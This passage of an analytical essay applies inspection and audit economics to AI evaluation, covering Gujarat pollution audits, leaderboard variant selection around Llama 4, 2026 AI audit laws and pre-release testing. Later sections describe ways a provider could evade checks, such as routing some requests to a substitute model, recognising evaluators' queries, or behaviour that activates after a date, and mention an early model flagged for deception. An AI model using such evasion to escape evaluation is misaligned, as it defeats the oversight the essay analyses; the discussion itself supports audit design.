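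The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the electricity, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. In terms of the classic inspection game, its penalty was probably smaller than its gain.

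Even the reformed audits may have understated pollution, because factories knew when the auditors would visit. They could run their filters or burn less fuel on those days, as the American counties cut back when the monitor was on.

The lesson about who pays the auditor should also apply to AI, because it concerns the auditor's income rather than what is being inspected. The reform tentatively cost an estimated $1,300 or so per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water.

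Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder with AI systems than with factories. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but two teams that honestly test an AI system for deception may disagree. If their pay depended on agreement, they would have a reason to run the same obvious tests and avoid original ones. Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. An AI auditor may need months to learn how one developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first get to know the client, as in financial auditing.

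An assigned auditor can later become dependent on the party it inspects. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, examines Chinese cities whose air monitors are run by firms they did not choose. Some cities signed other contracts with the firm assigned to them, and air pollution dropped around the time of signing. The pattern is absent among officials aged 58 or older, who are less likely to be promoted. If these contracts reward favourable readings, as the title implies, a regulator must also control the auditor's other business with the inspected party. For AI, this could include consulting work or early access to new systems.

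### Random inspections that missed the worst polluters

While the audit experiment was running, the same researchers and regulator tested the simpler idea of sending government inspectors more often. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories. Inspectors normally decide where to go, but the researchers assigned the extra visits at random within the group. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments on poverty, each factory in the group was certain to get one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three inspections a year on average.

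Compliance rose only slightly. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the study, reports that factories in this group were more than twice as likely to receive a citation, an official notice of a violation. But the extra inspections didn't uncover additional extreme polluters, the ones the regulator punishes severely. The average inspection in this group cost a factory about half as much as one under the usual system.

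When inspectors could choose which factories to visit, they concentrated on those they suspected. Half of all factories received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Duflo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and estimate that inspections reduce pollution three times as much when the regulator chooses the factories as when they are chosen at random. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model's assumptions about how factories and inspectors behave, but the weak effect of the real random inspections is consistent with it.

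An invented example shows how targeting can make such a difference. Suppose that ten out of 100 factories pollute heavily enough to face a severe penalty, and that the regulator can carry out 100 inspections. If it chooses factories at random, about ten inspections will be at heavy polluters. If it targets factories it suspects and is right only 30% of the time, 30 inspections will be at heavy polluters, three times as many.

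This is consistent with the theory that the best audits are random, because the audit rate in those models can still vary with what each person reports. The extra inspections in Gujarat were randomized more crudely, without using what the regulator already knew. A better rule would give suspicious factories a higher chance of inspection and keep the dates secret.

Random inspections can also work reasonably well where more of the sites face the threat of a penalty. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a 2017 conference abstract, covers US workplace safety inspections, some of which the agency had assigned at random. On average, the inspections led to 9% fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the next five years. Early estimates in the abstract suggest that the agency could have prevented 66% more injuries at the workplaces it inspected, for the same money, by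 choosing those where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit.

As in the model of the two harms, targeting also has a drawback, because a factory that knows the regulator considers it clean has less reason to stay clean. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so some of the factories it rarely visited may have polluted more than it thought.

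An AI regulator would start with even less information than Gujarat's inspectors, who had years of readings from the same factories. A new AI system may have no record, and its predecessor's record may be of little use in judging it. Better monitoring could help. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of the introduction of air monitors in China, found that the monitors led officials to take more action against local firms and to target it better, and that pollution fell. Customer complaints and reports of failures could play a similar role for AI. The regulator should still make some inspections at random, to learn about developers it has no reason to suspect and to give them a reason to be careful.

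## AI leaderboards: submitting the best of many variants

A developer with several versions of a system can have them all tested before choosing which result to publish. This is easy on AI leaderboards, where a test costs the developer little and most readers look only at the final ranking.

The best-known leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of their contests, and a model that leads by 100 points should win about 64%.

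### Llama 4

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model that had scored 1417 on LMArena (launch announcement, quoted in Simon Willison's *Llama 4*). That score put Meta in second place, according to the abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. But the Maverick that anyone could download was a different version. It came 32nd when LMArena ranked it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), though the differences in score between models were often marginal.

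LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. LMArena complained in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta told The Verge that it tried all sorts of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) points out that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model "experimental". But Meta had not mentioned that the score didn't apply to the version people could download.

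In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was leaving to start his own company and had other complaints about Meta, but this claim fits what LMArena had found.

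Checking that the ranked version was the released one would have exposed the switch, but not how many other versions Meta had tried first.

### Counting the private variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count the private variants that developers tested. They combined records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 contests from early 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity, to find models being tested under code names. They attribute 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate vision leaderboard. They attribute ten on the main leaderboard to Google and none to academic laboratories.

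In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing 20 variants and publishing the best raises a developer's score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the paper still gives 100 points for ten variants. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100 points came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. LMArena also disputes several of the paper's other figures, but not its count of 27 variants.

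Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

LMArena also argued that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison found this argument disappointing because it doesn't address the objection that the developer can choose which model to release after seeing all the scores.

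### How much too high the best score is

Suppose that a developer submits 27 variants that are all equally good. Each score is the true quality plus an error, which depends on who happens to vote and what they ask. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each score has a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 is that lucky is

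1 − 0.977²⁷ = 47%.

On average, the best of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard errors too high. The last column below uses a standard error of 11 points, which comes from an experiment by Singh and colleagues.

| Variants tested | Average error in the best score (standard errors) | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

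In that experiment, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these are the usual 95% margins. LMArena replied that the margins overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer that can choose between the two scores can still publish the higher one.

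Selection matters less if the errors are correlated. An error that affects all the variants equally doesn't help the developer choose a lucky one, and it is as likely to lower the scores as to raise them. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average error in the best score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 reduces the 22 points to 16, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces them to 7. Correlations should be high on a fixed test, where every variant answers the same questions, and lower on Arena, where different visitors judge each variant.

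Real differences between the variants also reduce the error, but they increase the developer's total advantage. Let s be the standard error and t the standard deviation of the variants' true quality, also normally distributed. The best of 27 scores is then on average 2.0 × √(s² + t²) above the quality of a typical variant. A share t²/(s² + t²) of this is real, and the rest is luck. With s = 11, the results in points are:

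| Spread in true quality (t) | Best score above a typical variant | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 11 | 31 | 16 | 16 |
| 22 | 49 | 39 | 10 |

This also explains most of the disagreement about the size of the advantage. LMArena's estimate of an 11-point gain from 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about 5 points among the variants' scores, while the simulation's 50-point gain from 20 variants implies about 27. Chance alone produces an error of roughly 6 points after 3,000 votes, so LMArena's estimate is reasonable if the variants are equally good. The simulation's estimate is reasonable if the variants differ in quality, and much of the 50-point gain would then reflect a better model.

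A developer that will publish only its best score has a reason to submit variants that differ a lot, because the low scores will go unpublished. It can also overtake a better rival. Suppose the rival submits one system that is really 20 points better. If the weaker developer also submits just one, it will score higher about 10% of the time. If it submits 27 variants, each as good as that one, and publishes the best score, it will score higher slightly more than half the time.

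### Testing the winner again

A fresh test of the winning variant removes the luck, because the new errors had no influence on which variant won. In the table above, the new score would on average include the real improvement but not the luck in the last column. This works only if the evaluator discards the old votes. If she adds 2,000 fresh votes to the 1,000 that decided the winner, a third of the luck remains, or about 7 of the 22 points.

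A new test with the same kind of voters can't show whether those voters like what customers need. LMArena argues that private testing helps developers find their best models, "and that is a good thing". This is true if the voters' taste is a good guide to usefulness. But if they favor long answers and emoticons even when these aren't useful, the developer will find the variant that best exploits that preference, and the new test will confirm the result.

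Developers also learn from private tests what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. They also trained a small model on different mixtures of data. Increasing the share of leaderboard contests in the data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate against a rival from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests from the leaderboard. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI as the judge, so the gain on the live leaderboard could be quite different.

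### When selected evidence is informative

A reader who knows about the selection can allow for it. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) study an evaluator who judges an unknown quality from test results with random errors. They ask whether she learns more from results drawn at random or from the highest of a larger number, picked by someone who wants to impress her. One of their examples is an exam in which candidates choose which questions to answer.

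If the errors are normally distributed, she learns more from the selected results. Selection raises a result, but she can subtract the expected increase. Selection also makes the result more predictable, because very large errors are so rare that the best of many scores usually falls within a narrow range. The best of 27 scores varies about half as much as a single score.

With exponentially distributed errors, large positive errors are more common, so the best of 27 results varies about a quarter more than a single result, and selection harms the evaluator. For the Gumbel distribution, which lies between the two, selection raises the results without changing their spread, so it doesn't affect her. In general, let F(ε) be the probability that an error is at most ε. When she sees a single result, more selection helps her if log(−log F(ε)) is concave in ε and harms her if it is convex.

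Leaderboard scores average over many votes, so their errors should be close to normal, which is the favourable case. But the evaluator has to know how many variants the developer tested. The table shows how far off her estimate of quality would typically be with 27 equally good variants, if the standard error is 11 points and she has no other information.

| What she sees | Typical error |
|---|---|
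| The score of one variant, chosen in advance | 11 points |
| The best of 27, and she knows there were 27 | 6 points |
| The best of 27, and she takes it at face value | 23 points |
| One score or the best of 27, equally likely, and she doesn't know which | 14 points |
| All 27 scores | 2 points |

So hidden selection makes her estimate worse even if she suspects it and corrects for it as well as she can. An earlier version of the theory, *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018), also covers selection that the evaluator is unsure about or doesn't anticipate. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory experiment based on their model, found that participants playing researchers manipulated samples much as the theory predicts, but those playing evaluators departed from it significantly. Participants playing researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate.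 It therefore seems unwise to rely on a leaderboard's readers to correct for selection.

In theory, developers might themselves disclose how many variants they tested. One that had tested a single variant would want to say so, because its score would then look more impressive. Those that had tested two would want to distinguish themselves from those that had tested three, and so on, until readers assumed the worst of anyone who stayed silent. But this works only if outsiders can verify the claims, and outsiders can't see a developer's private tests. Arena can, so it could print the number of variants next to each score.

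### A simulated market for AI systems

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market where benchmark scores influence which developers attract customers and funding. Six developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work over 40 rounds. Language models make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and simple rules make them in others. The main measure of gaming is the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matches best.

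In the language-model runs, the gap shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and grew on the other three when hidden benchmarks replaced public ones. One of the three was a clinical reasoning test that was supposed to measure mainly medical knowledge. The hidden version gave more credit for general reasoning, where the developers were stronger, so their scores went up without any benefit to customers.

These changes came from the assumption that hidden tests weight skills differently from public ones, not from secrecy itself. In control runs where both sets of tests used the same weights, the gap on any given benchmark grew in 40–70% of runs, about as often as expected by chance. In the rule-based runs, more than 90% of the effect came from scoring the same systems differently, and hardly any from developers building different systems. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about whether hidden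 tasks, like those in *Strategic Evaluation*, would change what developers supply.

Dave and colleagues also let the evaluator become a company that sells extra submissions and early information about new benchmarks. They ran this version only twice with language models. The gap grew slightly both times, by 0.011 and 0.008, as one would expect if developers publish their best scores. Since the developers bought submissions and information together, the runs can't separate the two effects. The market also became less concentrated in these runs, but more concentrated in the 30 rule-based ones.

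The paper's formula for the effect of selection, √(2 ln N) standard errors, is too high when there are few variants, giving 2.6 instead of 2.0 for 27 variants. Even without paid submissions, the simulated leaderboard never lowers a published score, so it keeps each developer's luckiest result so far. Dave and colleagues do not test a limit on submissions, the publication of every score, or a fresh test of the winner, so the simulation can't show which would reduce gaming most.

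### Arena's rules in late 2026

The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets a developer privately test several unreleased variants, each under its own code name. Arena normally collects at least 1,000 votes on each, but the developer can withdraw a variant at any time. Arena then shares the results privately and removes the variant. If the developer later releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes.

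In its reply to the study, LMArena promised a label of this kind only for developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and only until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. By September 2025, LMArena's published policy (2025) applied the label to every model tested privately before release, without giving the number of fresh votes needed to remove it. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) added a way to release a model early on the site, which requires the developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

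Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to a small number of variants at a time, such as three. Arena has done neither, but it now keeps a public list of retired models and usually gives public models an equal chance of appearing in contests, which partly meets two of their other recommendations.

Collecting fresh votes for the winning variant is a good remedy for lucky scores. Testing 27 variants takes about 27,000 votes, so another 2,000 for the winner add little. A limit of three variants would still leave an average error of about 9 points, but it would restrict how far a developer can search for whatever voters happen to like. Publishing every score would let readers see that search.

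Arena already makes a stricter commitment for models that are public when testing begins. Neither Arena nor the developer can stop such a test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. Extending this rule to private variants might drive some developers away. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company supports itself by selling evaluations to customers that include AI developers, so like the auditors in Gujarat, it depends on income from the companies it assesses.

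## Current rules on who selects the system, who inspects it and who pays

Governments began to regulate the inspection of advanced AI systems in earnest in 2026. Most American rules let the developer make the choices that matter in the models above, such as who inspects the system and which version the inspector sees.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model through its normal interface or request its source code. It could start using such powers on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

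Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) on 6 July 2026. From 2028, developers must hire an independent auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

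California regulates AI auditors through two laws signed on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI rules must register from 2029. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, developers don't have to buy an audit, but having one can reduce their legal liability. The governor has since brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

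Federal inspection is voluntary. A June executive order encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators 30 days of access before a release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document that commits the companies to internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight.

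| | Version inspected | Who picks and pays the inspector | What the developer knows in advance | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | The model that the Commission asks for | The Commission | The purpose and deadline of a request, once it arrives | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possibly a recall |
| **Illinois** | None in particular, because the audit covers the developer's procedures | The developer | One audit a year, with the depth left to professional standards | A published report with redactions, and a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
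| **California** | Depends on the audit | The developer, if it wants an audit | When the audit will happen, since it decides whether to have one | The auditor recommends remedies |
| **US order of June 2026** | An unreleased model that the developer chooses to share | The federal government | That the review comes in the 30 days before release | Not public as of September 2026 |
| **White House accord** | Not specified | Each company works with its own evaluator | Left to the company | A committee of the company's board sees that somebody fixes the problem |

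### Who hires the auditor

The Illinois law forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids fees that depend on the result. This rules out the crudest kind of influence, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The factories in Gujarat also hired and paid their own auditors, who then reported false readings.

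A fixed fee doesn't remove this problem. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 on each annual audit, and each year the developer rehires a lenient auditor with a probability of 90% and a strict one with a probability of 60%. The lenient auditor can expect ten audits in total and the strict one two and a half. Leniency is therefore worth $1.5 million to the auditor, although the developer pays the same fee whatever the auditor concludes.

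California's rules go further on independence. An auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer within the past 12 months. It must also keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If the state used those documents to recheck a random sample of audits, the checks would resemble the engineers' repeat measurements in Gujarat. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that the industry can't be expected to "grade its own homework". Under her law, the developer can still choose its auditor, but only from a list of registered auditors.

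Because the audits are optional, the developers most likely to buy one are those that expect to pass. Customers could therefore infer that a developer without an audit expected to fail, but that inference would be unreliable if many honest developers also had no audit, perhaps because audits were expensive.

The White House accord contains even less detail about the inspector. Each company agrees to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The companies have no common auditor or agreed testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though they will meet regularly to set standards. Common standards would make it harder for one company to choose an unusually easy test, but all six companies would benefit from a standard they can all pass.

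Some developers have also pledged to host outside evaluators inside the company, and California's governor is considering placing state-approved auditors at the most advanced developers. An evaluator who works there every day could see both the version the developer releases and the ones it discards, which outsiders can't see on a leaderboard. The evaluator could also observe a test unannounced. But someone who spends months among the developer's staff may come to depend on their goodwill, especially if the developer can end the arrangement. Paying evaluators from a common fund would reduce this risk, as would letting an outside body appoint and replace them.

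### What a yearly audit commits anyone to

The saver in the model of Kovařík and colleagues would have found it hard to keep a promise to inspect. A law that requires an annual audit commits her to inspecting.

However, the Illinois law largely leaves open how thorough audits must be, though it sets how often they happen. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for AI. In the example with two checks, the evaluator gained very little from a rule that left the depth open.

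Each developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. These rules do not require the auditor to run the system. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had carried out every test it promised without learning whether the tests were any good.

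Since breaking its framework is an offence, a developer has a reason to promise little in it. An auditor can check whether a developer has kept a commitment to 1,000 hours of outside testing before each release, but almost any amount of testing would satisfy a commitment to "appropriate" testing. The developer must publish its framework and give reasons for any material change, so customers and competitors can at least see when a promise gets weaker.

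The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. However, it may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and take no notes or copies. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

The Illinois General Assembly set the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first-violation maximum is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the audit rule covers. If a developer could earn an extra $5 million by breaking its framework and releasing a month earlier, a $1 million fine would not deter it on its own, even if the auditor were certain to notice. The maximum European fine rises with turnover, from €15 million for a company with a turnover of €500 million to €300 million for one with a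 turnover of €10 billion.

Raising the fine should do more good under this law than in the classic game, because the yearly audit is compulsory and evaluators can't respond by inspecting less.

The same maximum fine applies to a developer that skips the audit. If a truthful report would cost it more than $1 million in lost business, skipping the audit could be cheaper, at least once. But people would notice, because the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days of receiving it. The bad publicity may well be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

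### Testing before release

The audits in Illinois cover procedures, so most outside testing of the systems themselves still happens by agreement with developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a publicly funded government body, and METR, a non-profit research group in California, both test advanced systems before release. METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits from them. So neither has an auditor's usual reason to please the client. But both need the developer's permission to test an unreleased system, and a developer can decline to invite back an evaluator that has criticized it.

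METR described the terms of one such test in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025). METR had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about how it had developed the system, because some of METR's conclusions depended on facts that METR couldn't observe through testing. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

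The version that outsiders test before release often differs from the one that customers get, partly because testing takes weeks and the developer usually keeps training the system during that time. In 2025, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic reported the result in its own documentation and said it believed it had since largely fixed the problem. A rule that only the final version may be tested would have prevented this warning, which was useful because it came early. But only a test of the later version could show whether the fix had worked.

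Evaluators may also ask for a version with its safeguards switched off. Many developers add filters that block dangerous requests and also train the system to refuse them. If an evaluator tests the system with these safeguards on and gets no dangerous answers, she can't tell whether the system lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it. The difference matters if a criminal might find a way around the safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI gave the UK institute versions of its systems with some protections removed, so that the institute could test the remaining ones separately. A result from such a version shows what the system could do in the worst case, but is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would see dangerous answers.

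A difference between the tested and released versions isn't necessarily a sign of cheating. Meta's leaderboard entry was misleading because readers took its score to apply to the version they could download. To interpret a result, a reader needs to know which version the evaluator tested and what the developer changed afterwards. Ideally the evaluator would repeat a few tests on the final version, concentrating on whatever the changes were most likely to affect.

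The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, addresses the choice of system more directly than the American rules. For systems that pose the most serious risks, it asks developers to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can then compare the two, and the developer can't satisfy the rule by providing a less capable version. Models that are similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe are exempt.

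In Illinois, the developer has more say. Before releasing a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. But each developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. If the developer judges each update separately under that framework, small updates could add up to a very different system without triggering a new report.

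The federal review has a different weakness. Its rules were still secret in September, when a group of organisations asked the president to publish them (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In the models of auditing, it is better to hide only the individual targets. Here the public doesn't know how much inspection takes place either, while participating developers probably learn a good deal about the procedure. Customers therefore can't judge what it means for a system to have been through the review.

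### Showing that the inspected system is the one in use

Even if an evaluator has tested the final version of an online system, customers have to take the developer's word that this is the version they are using. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test that compares the public service with the evaluator's own copy of the approved system. The test sends the same requests to both many times and measures how much the two sets of answers differ overall. With an average of ten answers per request, it detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. The alterations included compressing the model to save money, adding a hidden watermark and training it further.

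They then tried the test on 31 commercial services that claimed to run one of four Llama models from Meta. Answers from 11 of them differed significantly from those of the original model. The providers weren't necessarily cheating, since one might compress a model to make it faster, or use slightly different settings, without making it less safe. But the result shows that customers often don't get exactly the system that somebody else tested, even when the provider has no inspection to evade.

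A provider that wants to evade the test can, for example, send only some requests to the substitute, or recognise the evaluator's questions and answer those with the approved system. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) find that tests based only on the text of the answers are unreliable against such tactics and against subtle changes to the system, such as compression. Tests work better if the service also reveals the probability it gave to each word, but many services don't.

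A standard calculation shows how much partial substitution helps the provider. Suppose the approved system refuses one kind of dangerous request 99% of the time and the substitute refuses it 97% of the time. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Refusal rate of the public service | Answers she needs from each system |
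|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | about 770 |
| 50% | 98% | about 2,300 |
| 10% | 98.8% | about 43,000 |

The provider can respond to more testing by substituting less often, as with a system that misbehaves rarely. Harm to customers then falls in proportion to the share of answers substituted, but the number of answers the tester needs to detect the substitution rises much faster.

Another approach is to prove which system produced the answers. The evaluator first computes a fingerprint of the approved model, a short code that would change if anybody altered the file. Some chips contain a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to change. The chip can sign a statement giving the fingerprint of the file it has loaded, and customers can check that it matches the evaluator's. Cai and colleagues consider this promising,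 although providers would have to adopt it and accept some loss of speed. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody breaks the protection.

Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need to trust the chip. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang describe a way to prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. For a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour), one proof took up to 15 minutes. That is far too slow for every answer in a conversation, and the largest commercial models are much bigger. It could be fast enough for spot checks if the customer received the answers first and then chose which ones to have proved. The provider would have to commit to the model it was using before the customer chose, so that it couldn't switch models afterwards.

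With either method, the fingerprint has to cover everything that affects behaviour. A developer can change a system a great deal without altering the model file, by rewriting its standing instructions, removing a filter or connecting it to new tools. The system may also contain the harmful behaviour from the start but show it only from a certain date, as HP's printers did. It would then pass every identity check, because it is the system the evaluator approved.

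Every legitimate update also changes the fingerprint, so somebody has to decide whether a security fix requires a new inspection. If every fix did, developers might leave known faults in place. One compromise would be to let developers make urgent changes immediately, as long as they send the evaluator a copy of each new version and she can test some of them at random.

### When a weak rule makes systems less safe

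The company that trains a model is often not the one that sells it to the final customer, so all these rules raise the question of which company should have to meet them. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show that a weak rule for the seller alone can make the product less safe than no rule.

In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and brings it to a safety level of β₀. A *specialist*, such as a software firm that adapts the system for hospitals, then raises the level to β₁. Safer products bring in more revenue, and the two companies share it, with a fraction δ going to the developer. The cost of adding safety grows with the square of the amount added. In the simplest case, the developer earns

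δβ₁ − β₀²,

and the specialist earns

(1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

Suppose that they split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5 and each company earns 0.188.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current level. The developer realises that it can stop investing in safety and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a tiny profit. The developer's earnings rise to 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

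With this split, if the developer contributes nothing, it earns half of the required level, which is more than 0.188 whenever the requirement is above 0.375. A requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore reduces safety. The table's first column gives the required levels. The rows for 0.49 and for both companies use the paper's examples, and the other two regulated cases follow from the same formulas.

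| Required safety level | Added by developer | Added by specialist | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

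Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some weak requirement for the specialist will backfire no matter how the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The range of harmful requirements is wider when the developer gets a larger share. A requirement above the unregulated level can't backfire in this way, though it may leave the specialist with no profit.

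In the last row, where each company has its own requirement, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They couldn't have achieved this through an informal agreement, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would have done better to add only 0.25. The regulation makes each company's promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

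These results assume that customers pay more for a safer product, since otherwise neither company would invest in safety without a rule. They also assume that the specialist can add to the developer's safety work but can't undo it, whereas in practice further training can weaken a model's safeguards. The general proof covers only one specialist and a single measure of quality. Laufer and colleagues get similar results in simulations where the companies choose performance as well as safety. In one example with three specialists, a rule for the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three fields.

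Above all, this model assumes that the regulator can see exactly how safe a product is and that nobody breaks the rules, so the specialist can't supply a product that only looks safe. If it could, it would have a strong reason to try when a requirement left it with almost no profit, and the regulator would need to inspect most carefully where the rule was hardest to meet.

The Illinois law puts its audit duty on the companies that train the models, so this theorem doesn't apply to it. The result is more relevant to rules for hospitals or banks that use AI, if those rules require slightly less safety than the products already provide. A model developer could then reduce its safety work and leave its customers to make up the shortfall.
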